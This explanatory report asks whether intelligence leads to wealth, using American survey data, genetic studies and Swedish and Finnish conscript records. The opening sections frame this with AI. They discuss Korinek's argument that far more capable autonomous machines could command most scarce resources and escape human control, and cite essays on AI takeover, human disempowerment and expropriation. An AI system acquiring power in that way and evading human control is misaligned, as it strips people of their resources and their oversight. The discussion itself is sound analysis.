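# Intelligence and wealth in history, and whether the smartest end up owning everything

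## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists and economists have spent decades comparing people's scores on cognitive tests with their later schooling, jobs and pay to find out whether smarter people end up richer. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) now ask a larger version of that question. If machines become much more capable than people at nearly everything, will they also end up owning nearly everything? In this report, a take-all outcome is one in which the most capable party holds nearly all resources and everyone else's share tends to zero.

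Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, plainly states the case for expecting the smartest to end up owning everything. "Intelligence confers power," he says in an undated article, with footnotes running to 2019, from the university's Darden School of Business. He says humans have so far been the most intelligent beings on the planet, and they own and control all its resources. As machines become more sophisticated and autonomous, he says, the machines will exert more and more of that power.

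In his economic account, Korinek treats people and machines as the same sort of unit: each uses up scarce resources, such as food or electricity, to keep going, and each supplies labour. Autonomous machines, or people rich enough to enhance themselves, become orders of magnitude more productive than ordinary humans. Without stealing anything, they then command a growing share of what is scarce, until most people fall below subsistence. In an interview with Newman (2018), *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*, Korinek says that even AI systems that respect human life would probably consume a lot of land and energy, which would drive up prices and impoverish people. He sees the loss of human control over such systems as a further risk. He also thinks that technological progress could in principle make everybody better off, given enough political will.

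Sceptics reply, citing human history, that test scores predict income and wealth only weakly, and that retirees and heirs keep fortunes they could no longer earn or never could have earned. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that intelligence is one advantage among several, alongside money and allies, and that there is no known reason why it should always outweigh the others.

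### Three claims that people run together

Korinek and the sceptics are not quite talking about the same thing. At least three claims travel under the idea that the smartest take everything:

- The individual claim: smarter people tend to be richer than less smart people.
- The lawful claim: the smartest party ends up with nearly everything through work, trade, saving and investment under existing law.
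- The expropriation claim: the smartest party ends up with nearly everything by taking it, without the owners' consent and without adequate payment, either by force or by changing the law.

Nearly all the numbers concern the individual claim. However strongly or weakly they support it, they don't settle the lawful claim or the expropriation claim.

Part of the trouble is that the data cover a narrow range. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that all data on the market value of human IQ (intelligence quotient, a test score) concern differences within one species, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Someone who measured only people between 1.75 and 1.80 metres tall might well conclude that height hardly matters in basketball. Grace doubts that humans are so alike in ability, but even if she is right, studies of people cannot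 cover a gap as large as the one Korinek has in mind.

A correlation also doesn't measure who holds what share of wealth. It runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If income rose in a perfect straight line with test scores, but the cleverest person earned only three times the average, the correlation would be 1 and nobody would own everything. Wealth can also become concentrated when the correlation is weak. If one party's capital grows by 7 percent a year and everyone else's by 4 percent, and nobody spends any of it, a party that starts with 1 percent of all wealth holds about 15 percent after a century and about 75 percent after two. That three-point advantage is hard to detect in any single year because returns vary by much more. Human fortunes rarely compound undisturbed for so long, because people spend, die and divide their estates.

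The people in these studies also live under police and courts, so a clever person who wants her neighbour's house has to buy it. We can learn almost nothing from such data about what a far more capable party would do if nobody could enforce the law against it. Greater ability alone would not determine what it did. The essay *The case for AI property rights* argues that violent expropriation can be unattractive even where it is easy, because everyone has to fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing, which leaves little to buy.

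Another essay, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, contrasts power that comes from intelligence with "keyholder" power, which comes with a title or an office. Its author is not sure that any individual has ever broken through a system of keys as drastically and quickly as people fear AI could. The rise of humans is a precedent for a species doing so, though the author grants that the cases are not quite analogous, since keyholder power hardly existed before humans created it.

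Machines could gain a great deal without people losing. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money as a form of power because it helps with a wide range of goals, and he argues that showing AI systems will acquire vast power does not yet show that humans will be disempowered. In a growing economy, an owner's share can shrink towards zero while their holdings increase. But a small share hurts more when more of what people need is in fixed supply, which is why Korinek's point about land and energy matters. If human incomes double while the price of land goes up tenfold, people can buy only a fifth as much land as before, however large the economy has become. Bales also distinguishes losing the capacity to build a decent life from losing influence over the course of civilisation, and a comfortable minority owner could lose only the influence.

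### What an intelligence test measures

In this report, a person's "intelligence" or "cognitive ability" means what intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) trace the first modern test to the French psychologist Alfred Binet. In 1905 he put together thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child's result with those of other children the same age. Modern versions of the Stanford-Binet, the American descendant of his test, cover five areas: fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on stored knowledge), knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. John Raven's progressive matrices use little language. The test taker sees a short sequence of shapes and picks the image that best continues it.

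Psychologists combine such different tasks into one score because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) that found this pattern in all 460 of its data sets. Researchers disagree about why. Many credit a general mental ability, while others think that a safe and stimulating home prepares children for every kind of test. Strenze does not claim to resolve the dispute. It matters for any argument about wealth because, to the extent that scores reflect a prosperous home, some of the link between scores and later wealth is an effect of family wealth.

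Strenze uses "ability" to mean the potential to do something given enough motivation and opportunity. Test scores don't directly measure motivation or opportunity, and they leave out savings and connections.

A score is also relative. Psychologists scale the results so that the average is 100, and in the United States they usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. An IQ of 130 therefore describes a position within some group of people. Legg and Hutter point out that this scaling doesn't work for machines, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. Some of the tasks are also unsuitable, because digit memory and arithmetic are trivial for a computer. Yudkowsky compares using IQ for machines to designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test that takes the average pigeon as its standard.

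So researchers who work on machines have looked for a wider definition. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That is useful for comparing a chess program with a dog, but it causes a problem when the question is about wealth. Money helps with almost any goal, so a rich person has more ability to achieve goals than a poor one. If intelligence means only that ability, the richest people are the most intelligent, however well or badly they think. The take-all claim is then true by definition, and no historical evidence could count against it.

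Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this circularity if read strictly, because "a wide range of environments" includes ones where the agent starts with nothing, and there an heir would not have the estate. People who use the definition loosely can easily leave out the range of environments.

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* takes a position in between. It uses "intelligence" in a sense that requires rationality in thinking and acting, so an overconfident person, or one without willpower, may not count as very intelligent despite a high IQ score. This usage is reasonable, but self-control probably helps people to save. Counting it as part of intelligence, rather than as a separate cause of wealth, therefore strengthens the link between intelligence and wealth by definition alone. For people, the narrow meaning is safer. For AI systems, a test score means little, so capability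 at stated tasks can be used instead, provided that it excludes the system's resources.

### Wealth, income and correlation

Income is what a person or household receives over a year. Wealth, or net worth, is what they own minus what they owe at one date. A young surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, and a retired shopkeeper who owns her house may have the opposite. Simple bookkeeping connects the two:

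wealth at the end of the year = wealth at the start + returns on it + earnings + gifts and inheritances − taxes and spending

Ability can affect earnings, investment returns and spending habits, but it has much less to do with who inherits. Whether the smartest end up owning everything is a question about wealth, but there is more research on income. Strenze's list of meta-analyses, for example, includes income but not net worth.

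The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When values follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two. A test score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than roughly 98 percent of people's scores.

To calculate a correlation, written r, a statistician converts each person's test score and income into standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and averages the products. The best straight-line prediction is then:

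expected income = r × test score (both in standard deviations from the average)

If r = 0.3, a person 2 standard deviations above the mean in test score has an expected income 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The square of r is the share of income's variance (its standard deviation squared) that the straight line accounts for, here 0.09, or 9 percent. The other 91 percent is associated with everything else, including family, region, luck and measurement error.

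In money, with an invented average of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000, the prediction is $84,000. It is a loose one. Actual incomes still scatter around it with a standard deviation of about $38,000, and if that scatter followed a bell curve, roughly one in four people with a score of 130 would earn less than the average. (Real incomes have a long upper tail, so the true fraction would differ.)

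A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Jay Zagorsky (2007) tracked 7,403 Americans across 25 years, and a textbook figure from the publisher Macmillan gives the correlation between their test scores and later income as +.30. Strenze's own pooled estimate, from 31 studies and 58,758 people, is lower, at .20. His list also covers other kinds of success, and the same arithmetic applies to them:

| Outcome | r with test score | Variance accounted for | Expected outcome at a score of 130 |
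| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educational attainment | .56 | 31% | +1.12 standard deviations |
| Occupational attainment | .43 | 18% | +0.86 |
| Income | .20 | 4% | +0.40 |
| Creativity | .17 | 3% | +0.34 |
| Negotiation success | .07 | 0.5% | +0.14 |

Test scores predict schooling much better than they predict pay. The negotiation figure is shaky because it rests on only five studies and 862 people, but it gives some reason to doubt that the more intelligent negotiator gets the better deal.

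An r squared of 9 percent can still reflect a meaningful difference, since 0.6 standard deviations is the distance from the middle of a bell curve to about the 73rd percentile. But a correlation doesn't establish a cause. In Strenze's data, parental income predicts a person's income exactly as well as the test score does, at .20, although most studies still find some effect of test scores after controlling for family background. And because r describes a whole population with one straight line, it can hide a different pattern among the few people at the top, who own a large part of all wealth.

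### How the cases divide

The cases are divided by whether the parties share an enforceable law, because that separates lawful accumulation from expropriation. American baby boomers, top earners in Sweden and Finland, retirees, heirs, lottery winners and skilled investors are all cases of individuals under one law. These cases have the best data and the smallest gaps in ability. Among groups under one law, such as inventors and the nations they live in, knowledge spreads, and the people around an inventor may gain more from the invention than the inventor does. Conquerors shared no enforceable law with the people they conquered, and humans share none with other species, so evidence on the expropriation claim has to come mainly from these two cases.

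AI systems need separate treatment, both as managers of capital and as possible owners of it, because their history is still unfolding. The human and animal cases can show who ended up with the resources and how they got or kept them, which helps in judging whether the same methods would work if one of the parties were software. Under present law an AI system owns nothing, and whatever it earns goes to a person or a company, so a person or company could end up owning everything even if an AI system were the most capable party.

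## American baby boomers: test scores and net worth

Most research on test scores and money covers only income, but *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) also examined net worth. Zagorsky found that people with higher scores earned more, but his regressions showed no statistically distinguishable relationship between scores and wealth. "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth," he said in Ohio State University's press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007).

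That goes further than his data support. High scorers in the survey do own more than low scorers. The difference disappears only when the regression compares people with similar schooling and life circumstances, which depend partly on ability.

### What the survey measured

The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has interviewed the same Americans repeatedly since that year. They were born between 1957 and 1964, at the end of the baby boom. When they were young, they took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the US military uses to screen recruits. It combines subtests in arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. It therefore depends more on what people learn at school than Raven's matrices do, but researchers have long used it as a measure of intelligence. Zagorsky compared the scores of 7,403 people with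 what they reported about their finances in 2004, when they were about 40 to 47.

Interviewers ask about the home, mortgage, savings, vehicles and debts separately, and researchers calculate total wealth from the answers, because people tend to underestimate the total themselves. Zagorsky (2000), in *Do individuals know how much they are worth?*, found that the typical person believed they had only 62 cents for every dollar they owned. An extra dollar of real wealth raised the perceived amount by 27 cents. Adding up the items is better than asking for a guess, but many people report owning an asset, especially a financial one, without saying what it is worth, so researchers have to estimate its value.

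In Zagorsky's abstract, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, with other factors held constant (the low end is $202 in the press release). Using the press release's low end, the income difference between scores of 100 and 130 is roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

The wealth figures are less regular. Aho (2007), in a press report on the study, gives a median net worth of $83,918 for people with a score of 105 but only $71,445 for people with a score of 110, even though the two groups had the same median income. Scientific American also noted this dip, but it is weak evidence of anything. If the scores follow a bell curve, each five-point band holds about 800 or 900 people, and net worth within a band varies so much that neighbouring medians can easily differ by 15 percent by chance.

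Aho reports that the median baby boomer's wealth equalled 18.6 months of income, while people with scores of 125 or above had a little more than two years' worth. If both groups had equal incomes, the top group would have about 30 percent more wealth. But their incomes differed, and if the top group earned a hypothetical 40 percent more, it would have about 80 percent more wealth. A blog post, *Income, wealth, and IQ* (2015), uses similar survey data and also reports a large gap, with people in the top tenth of scores typically having more than twice the wealth of people with average scores by early middle age. One reader doubted the post's dollar amounts because they seemed too high for medians. They may be means, which a few large fortunes can raise substantially.

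The raw link between test scores and net worth is positive but loose. In a passage Aho quotes, Zagorsky wrote that few people with below-average scores have high incomes, but relatively many of them are wealthy.

### Why the regression finds no link

A regression with controls estimates how much wealth differs between people with different test scores who are alike in the other factors the researcher includes. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) gives results for two of these factors. Beyond a certain point, each additional year of school was associated with more than $2,200 of extra net worth, and divorce with a loss of more than $28,000.

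The trouble is that schooling is partly an effect of ability. In its simplest form, the relationship looks like this:

schooling = a × ability + other causes

wealth = b × ability + c × schooling + other causes

Putting the first line into the second gives:

wealth = (b + a × c) × ability + other causes

The total effect of ability on wealth is b + a × c, where a × c is the part that works through schooling. A regression that holds schooling constant estimates only b. Suppose ability makes people rich solely by getting them into medical school. Then b is zero, and the regression shows no effect of ability even if surgeons are rich, because it compares surgeons who have high scores with surgeons who have somewhat lower ones. The same thing happens when a researcher holds occupation, marriage or income constant.

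Estimates differ on how much of the link between test scores and income runs through schooling and careers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?* uses the same survey and finds that about half of the effect of test scores on income runs through education. *Outcome Associations*, a personal reanalysis of the survey, finds that most of the link between scores and earnings does not run through education, employment or job complexity. Either way, a regression that controls for schooling and careers will understate the total effect of test scores.

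Zagorsky's regression tests whether clever people build up more wealth than less clever people in the same circumstances. That is a reasonable way to find out whether they save or invest better. But to know who ends up with the money, we need the total difference in wealth, including any that comes from differences in circumstances.

The total may not be very large either. Compare two people who are one standard deviation, or 15 points, apart:

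- At $202 to $616 a point, the higher scorer earns about $3,000 to $9,200 more a year. Saving a tenth of that for twenty years, with no return, gives $6,000 to $18,500.
- If she has 1.4 more years of school, which is about what Strenze's correlation of .56 implies, the $2,200 a year adds $3,100.
- *Outcome Associations* finds 27 percent lower odds of divorce per standard deviation. If half of average scorers divorce, her risk is 8 percentage points lower, which is worth about $2,200.

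Together these add up to between $11,000 and $24,000, or roughly 15 to 30 percent of the median net worth of people near the middle of the range. This estimate is rough because it leaves out investment returns and uses two numbers from the regression being criticised. But it shows how ability could noticeably raise wealth through ordinary channels and still have a coefficient near zero once those channels are held constant.

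The true effect can also be sizable even when the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wealth is so skewed that a handful of people own many times the median, and an ordinary regression in dollars is sensitive to what those few people happened to score. If wealth in the sample of 7,403 people had a standard deviation of $400,000, the standard error on the effect of 15 points would be about $4,600, or about $6,600 if the controls accounted for half of the variation in scores. With the larger standard error, the margin of error would be about $13,000 either way, and a true direct effect of $10,000 would usually go undetected.

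Random errors in reported wealth add more noise. They don't change the slope of the line on average, but they widen the scatter around it, which lowers the correlation and makes a real effect harder to detect. The correlation between scores and income was .30 in Zagorsky's single snapshot, while the Institute for Family Studies finds .46 using income over 26 waves of interviews, where good and bad years partly cancel out. Wealth at one date is also a snapshot, and it depends on that year's house and share prices.

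The respondents' age matters too. PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* describes research on this survey and its successor, which follows a younger cohort. General intelligence had a very small effect on income before age 25, but the effect grew substantially as people got older. People who spend their twenties at university also start saving later. By 40 to 47, the higher-scoring respondents had had perhaps two decades to turn their extra earnings into wealth, and they had about two more before retirement.

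### The same survey with a different result

Marks (2022), in *Cognitive Ability Has Powerful, Widespread and Robust Effects on Social Stratification*, also used the 1979 survey but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Holding family background, education and occupation constant, he found that each additional standard deviation of ability went with 43 percent more wealth at about age 35. In the younger cohort, first interviewed in 1997, the figure was 25 percent.

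Marks also controlled for schooling, so the control problem can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. He measured wealth in proportions rather than dollars, and only among people with positive wealth. In a regression in proportions, going from $20,000 to $40,000 counts as much as going from $2 million to $4 million, so the few very large fortunes no longer dominate. The restriction to positive wealth leaves out everybody who owed at least as much as they owned. That could include clever graduates with student loans as well as low scorers with car loans, so it isn't obvious which way the restriction pushes the result.

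Marks also considers whether test scores merely reflect a prosperous home. Adding family background to his models, including parents' income averaged over several years, reduced the coefficients for ability only marginally, while adding ability substantially reduced those for background. He concludes that background can't account for the effects of ability.

Part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half of the comparison has the same flaw as Zagorsky's regression, in reverse. If a prosperous home makes children richer partly by raising their test scores, then holding scores constant leaves out that part of the home's effect. *Income, wealth, and IQ* cites a Swedish study in which adoption from the poorest fifth of families into the richest raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points. This suggests that the omitted effect is real but small.

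The fall from 43 to 25 percent between the cohorts is curious because the link between ability and pay grew stronger. In *Outcome Associations*, a standard deviation of ability went with $7,370 more in annual earnings at ages 36 to 40 in the older cohort and $22,290 more in the younger one. Income and wealth also diverge among college graduates. *Is College Still Worth It?* (2019), in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Review*, reports that graduates still have higher incomes than people without degrees, but that their advantage in wealth has shrunk more noticeably for everyone born after 1940. Among families headed by someone with a postgraduate degree and born in the 1980s, the extra wealth was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of those graduates were still young, but the finding is a reason not to infer a person's wealth from their salary.

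### Genes and wealth at retirement

Genetic studies are another way to avoid some of these problems, because later schooling and income cannot change a person's genes. In *Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality*, Barth, Papageorge and Thom (2020) used a score that adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with years of education. Among older Americans, this score strongly predicted household wealth at retirement. Education and labour income did not fully explain the link, even with flexible controls.

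Barth and colleagues then looked for other explanations, including inheritances, mortality, attitudes to risk, investment choices, planning horizons and beliefs about the economy. They think skill with complicated financial decisions is part of the answer. This fits with a 2023 meta-analysis, listed in the bibliography of the National Longitudinal Surveys, which found a correlation of .62 between intelligence and financial literacy. A person who understands compound interest and holds some shares can end up much wealthier than a colleague on the same salary.

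A genetic score for schooling picks up all the reasons people stay in school, including patience and diligence, so this finding is not about intelligence alone. The economics blog post *Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) likewise says the result is "not mainly about IQ". Parents who pass on variants that favour schooling also tend to have more schooling themselves, and probably more money, so a comparison of unrelated people mixes the effects of the child's genes with those of the parents' circumstances.

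*Random Genetic Variation Links Personality to Earnings and Wealth* (Carvalho, van Alten and colleagues, 2026) avoids that mixture. At each place in the genome where people differ, a parent has two copies and passes one on at random. Once researchers hold the parents' genetic scores constant, the remaining differences in children's scores are effectively random and unrelated to how rich the family was. Carvalho and colleagues applied this method to about 39,000 people in the northern Netherlands, using genetic scores for five personality traits and tax records from 2006 to 2024. As a check, they tested 45 links between these scores and family background and found two statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

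Two of the traits affected household wealth, which averaged €195,543. A one-standard-deviation increase in the genetic score raised wealth by €4,344 for conscientiousness and €6,322 for emotional stability. Emotional stability also raised earnings by 3.3 percent. Conscientiousness had a much smaller effect on earnings, so its effect on wealth may come from what people do with their earnings.

These effects look tiny because the genetic scores have little effect on the traits. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score for conscientiousness raises measured conscientiousness by only 0.11 standard deviations. If the score affected wealth only through measured conscientiousness, a full standard deviation of the trait would add about €40,000, a fifth of average wealth. The margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate, and Carvalho and colleagues can't rule out that the same genes affect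 wealth in other ways.

The effect of conscientiousness on people's wealth rank changed little after the researchers added genetic scores for education, cognitive performance and depression. So people seem to get richer partly because of character traits that cognitive tests don't measure. The evidence on emotional stability is weaker here, because its effect on wealth fell to almost nothing when the researchers included depression in the model. But low emotional stability may reduce people's wealth partly through depression.

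### Saving, marriage, houses and risk

Zagorsky said that his data could not explain why high scorers earned more without being richer, but that the data suggested high scorers save less. The evidence for this is thin, and the top group in his own data had wealth equal to more months of income than the median boomer did. Neuroscience News' *Childhood IQ and Wealth* (2023) describes a British study in which Gladstone and Barrett compared the test scores of 5,858 people at age 10 with their finances as adults. Higher scorers had more savings and were more likely to have an investment account, even after accounting for adult income and childhood background.

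Personality and habits affect saving as well. Dolan (2023), in *New psychology research pinpoints personality traits related to wealth accumulation*, reports that diligent, organised people tend to have more wealth. Shaffer, in *Forethought and intelligence*, used data on 1,135 Americans to examine a model in which conscientious people become richer because they plan ahead, and how much planning helps depends on mental ability. If something like that is right, a fortune can't be cleanly divided into a part due to intelligence and a part due to character, because the effect of each depends on the other.

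Marriage lets two people share one home and one set of bills, while divorce splits their assets and adds a second household. In *Rich doesn't equal smart*, Zagorsky told Tripoli (2007) that the keys to wealth were "staying married, not getting divorced, thinking about savings." He contrasted these with intelligence, but they are related to it. *Outcome Associations* reports that higher scorers in the same survey were more likely to marry and less likely to divorce.

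The date someone bought a house can affect their wealth more than anything else about them. Someone who puts $20,000 down on a $200,000 house owns $60,000 of it if prices rise by 20 percent, even before paying back any of the loan. If prices fall by 10 percent, the $20,000 is gone. Two equally clever neighbours who bought five years apart can differ in wealth by more than the whole effect of ability outlined above. Inheritances and investment returns widen the spread further.

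Zagorsky found a curved relationship between test scores and financial distress. Among people with scores of 75 or below, 7.7 percent had a credit card at its limit. The share peaked at 12.1 percent for scores of 90, fell unevenly to 5.4 percent at 115, and then rose again. Above 125, about 6 percent had a card at its limit, 11 percent sometimes missed payments and, according to the Wilson Quarterly, 14 percent had gone bankrupt, still below the average rate.

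The rise at the top, from 5.4 to 6 percent, is too small to need an explanation. About 350 people in a sample of this size would score above 125, so the standard error on the 6 percent share is 1.3 percentage points, about twice the rise. Zagorsky guessed, when speaking to Tripoli, that some very intelligent people take financial risks because they are confident they can always earn more, and he may be right. The low rate at the bottom probably reflects access to credit, since people can't reach a credit limit if no bank will lend to them. Gladstone and Barrett found a similar hump in Britain, where people with average scores had the most debt.

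### What a weak correlation amounts to

Marks's 43 percent and Zagorsky's null result are closer than they seem. A rise of 43 percent is 0.36 on a natural logarithmic scale. If we assume that the logarithm of wealth has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is plausible for a skewed distribution, the correlation is about 0.36 ÷ 1.5 = 0.24, and ability accounts for about 6 percent of the variance. That correlation is near the .20 that Strenze found for income in his 2007 meta-analysis. Strenze called intelligence a powerful predictor of success, though not overwhelmingly better than parents' status or school grades.

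Whether ability adds a fixed amount to wealth or multiplies it matters much more outside the human range. If each standard deviation adds a small, fixed number of dollars, even an enormous advantage in ability adds little, but if each one multiplies wealth by 1.43, ten of them multiply it by about 36. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because no survey includes anyone with such an advantage. Many of the things that weaken the link between ability and wealth in people would also be missing or different for AI. A company that runs AI systems can't lose wealth in a divorce, and it can reinvest nearly all of its profits for as long as its owners want.

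Wealth rises about 43 percent with each standard deviation in test score, so someone who scores 130 can expect about twice the wealth of a similar person who scores 100. But with a correlation of 0.24, and assuming that test scores and the logarithm of wealth both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two people picked at random is the richer one only about 58 percent of the time.

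## Top earners in Sweden and Finland

Surveys are too small to show whether the link between test scores and pay changes among the very best paid. The top 1 percent of Zagorsky's 7,403 Americans, for example, is only 74 people. The Nordic countries have much better records, because for decades their armed forces gave most young men a cognitive test, and researchers can match the scores with official records of the men's later earnings.

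### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used these records for about 59,000 Swedish men. It compared their test scores at 18 or 19 with their average wages between the ages of 35 and 45. According to a press report, *You're right* (Low, 2023), the test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic.

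Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher test scores. Above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent earned twice as much as the men in the next two percentiles (Linköping University, 2023) but scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to test scores.

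### What a straight line predicts

Many people read this result as showing that ability stops mattering at the top. But an average of +1 among the best-paid men is about what a modest correlation implies. If earnings follow a bell curve after a suitable change of scale, the top 1 percent of earners are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The straight-line formula works in either direction, so with a correlation of 0.3:

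expected ability = 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean

That is an IQ of 112. Even if ability mattered equally at every level of pay, the best-paid 1 percent would be only moderately clever on average, because very clever people are rare and pay depends on many other things.

The flatness in ability among top earners is harder to explain. A man at the 90th percentile of earnings is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the line predicts that his ability is 0.38 standard deviations above the mean. Between the 90th percentile and the top 1 percent, average ability should rise by about 0.42 standard deviations, or 6 IQ points, but in Sweden it did not rise at all. Each percentile of the sample holds about 590 men, so the standard error on its average score is about 0.04, which is too small for chance to explain the absence of a 0.42 rise. Chance could easily produce a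 small dip between the top 1 percent and the men just below them, since it can make the averages of two neighbouring percentiles differ by about 0.1.

The level of the plateau depends on which average it is measured from. The Swedish army reports scores in stanines, nine bands each half a standard deviation wide, with 5 as the intended average. This sample's average was 5.45, according to Wash Park Prophet's blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023). In *IQ & Income*, another blogger, persistentruminator, looked at the paper's charts for single career years and found no wage percentile with an average score above about 7. A score of 7 is one standard deviation above the intended average but only about 0.8 above the sample's, and 0.8 is almost exactly what the line predicts for the top 1 percent.

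### Finland and Norway

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a reply to the Swedish paper, repeated the analysis for 336,000 Finnish men who had both an army test result and eleven years of earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish army's test has three sets of 40 multiple-choice questions: one based on Raven's matrices, one verbal and one arithmetic.

Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish graph looked much like the Swedish one. Average scores stayed close to 5 in the lower half of the earnings distribution and began to rise at about the 40th percentile. But in Finland they kept rising, and they rose fastest at the very top. Of the men in the top percentile of earnings, 29 percent were in the highest stanine, which is meant to hold 4 percent of everyone but held somewhat more because scores had risen gradually over the years. In Sweden, the share in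 the highest stanine fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

"Steeper near the top" needs some care, though. Percentiles squeeze the ends of a distribution: the 99th percentile of a bell curve is more than a standard deviation above the 90th, while the 60th is only a quarter of one above the 50th. A straight line in standard deviations therefore curves upwards when somebody plots it against percentiles. If ability and earnings both follow bell curves, the line implies:

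average ability percentile = Φ(r × z ÷ √(2 − r²))

Here z is the man's earnings in standard deviations from the mean, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentile. The table compares the formula's values with the Finnish results. The value 0.43 was chosen because it fits those results well.

| Percentile of earnings | Predicted ability percentile, r = 0.3 | Predicted, r = 0.43 | Finnish men |
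| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80th | 57 | 61 | 60 |
| 90th | 61 | 66 | 68 |
| Top 1 percent | 72 | 80 | 80 |

So at the top of the Finnish distribution, the relationship between test scores and earnings is close to a straight line, with a somewhat stronger correlation than in the American snapshot. This is not evidence that ability suddenly matters more among the best paid. Part of the higher correlation comes from averaging earnings over eleven years. Terviö also weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, though he got nearly the same shape with the army's own stanines.

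The Finnish results depart from the line mainly in the lower half, where average ability hardly changes between the poorest earners and the 40th percentile. This may be partly because recorded earnings can be low for many reasons. Terviö suspects that some men at every level of ability have recorded earnings near zero because they fall ill or live abroad without telling the authorities.

He then extended the work with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top percentile of earners in both countries scored about 1 standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored only about 0.5 higher than the bottom percentile. If scores rose evenly with earnings rank, the two gaps would be equal. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the *European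 Sociological Review*, which had also published the Swedish study. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released the replication files in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

The three authors also found that scores vary much less among top earners. Some high-scoring men earn very little, but hardly any of the lowest-scoring men are among the best paid. In Terviö's Finnish data, the middle half of scores spans about 1.5 standard deviations among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution but only 0.9 among those at the top. High-paying work seems to require a minimum of ability without going to everyone who has it, since a straight-line relationship with even scatter wouldn't produce that narrowing. Some of the narrowing could also come from the test, if the most able men got nearly every question right.

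### Why Sweden might differ

Terviö called the difference between the countries a mystery. Some of the possible explanations can be ruled out or at least weakened.

Men missing from the test data are unlikely to explain the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results. The Swedish test covers about 94 percent of native-born men in the relevant years. The Finnish test leaves out men who never served, so it covers about 85 percent of those who later earned well. If the missing 15 percent of Finland's top earners had low scores, the true curve could be flatter. But the top percentile of earners averages the 80th percentile of ability, while men at the 90th percentile of earnings average the 68th. Every missing man in the top percentile would need to have scored at the very bottom to bring its average down to the 68th.

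The rules for including men in the Swedish sample may matter more. According to the rules quoted by Wash Park Prophet, Keuschnigg and his co-authors started with the 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept the 59,387, fewer than one in ten, who were born in Sweden, had sat a compulsory test and had eleven years of data around the age of 40. The Finnish sample contains most native-born men from thirteen consecutive birth years. But a difference in samples would have to distort the top tenth of earners while leaving the rest of the curve almost unchanged, and it isn't obvious how it would do so. Requiring eleven complete years can't be the whole explanation, since it made little difference in Finland.

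Age does not explain the main result, because both studies averaged earnings over ages 35 to 45, although persistentruminator suggests that the Swedish study measured men earlier in their careers. Age may still affect how flat the plateau looks, since a surgeon or lawyer may not reach the top of the pay scale until 40. persistentruminator compared the Swedish results 2, 10 and 20 years into men's careers. At 10 years there was something close to a plateau, but at 20 years average ability still rose with pay, only more slowly above about the 90th percentile. These charts suggest that the plateau would be less flat if the study had followed the men for longer.

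The two studies also define earnings differently. The Swedish study used wages, while the Finnish data add income from running a business. A consultant who owns his company can often pay himself a moderate salary and take the rest as dividends, which the tax authorities treat as capital income. If clever men do this more often, fewer of them will appear in the top 1 percent of wages, which could help explain why the Swedish curve is flat there. Bastani and Waldenström (2022) provide some evidence for this in *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness*. They found that Swedes in the top tenth of ability reacted twice as strongly as average to a large jump in the tax rate, partly because able business owners shifted income. But Terviö points out that Finnish taxes encourage the same practice, and leaving business income out of his data barely changed the results.

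The Finnish wage data are also flawed, because Statistics Finland, the national statistical office, replaced each wage in the top percentile with the median of that percentile. This would normally make a relationship look weaker near the top, so it can't explain why Finland's is stronger. But it hides the difference in pay between a successful dentist and the head of a multinational, so a plateau could still exist within the top percentile.

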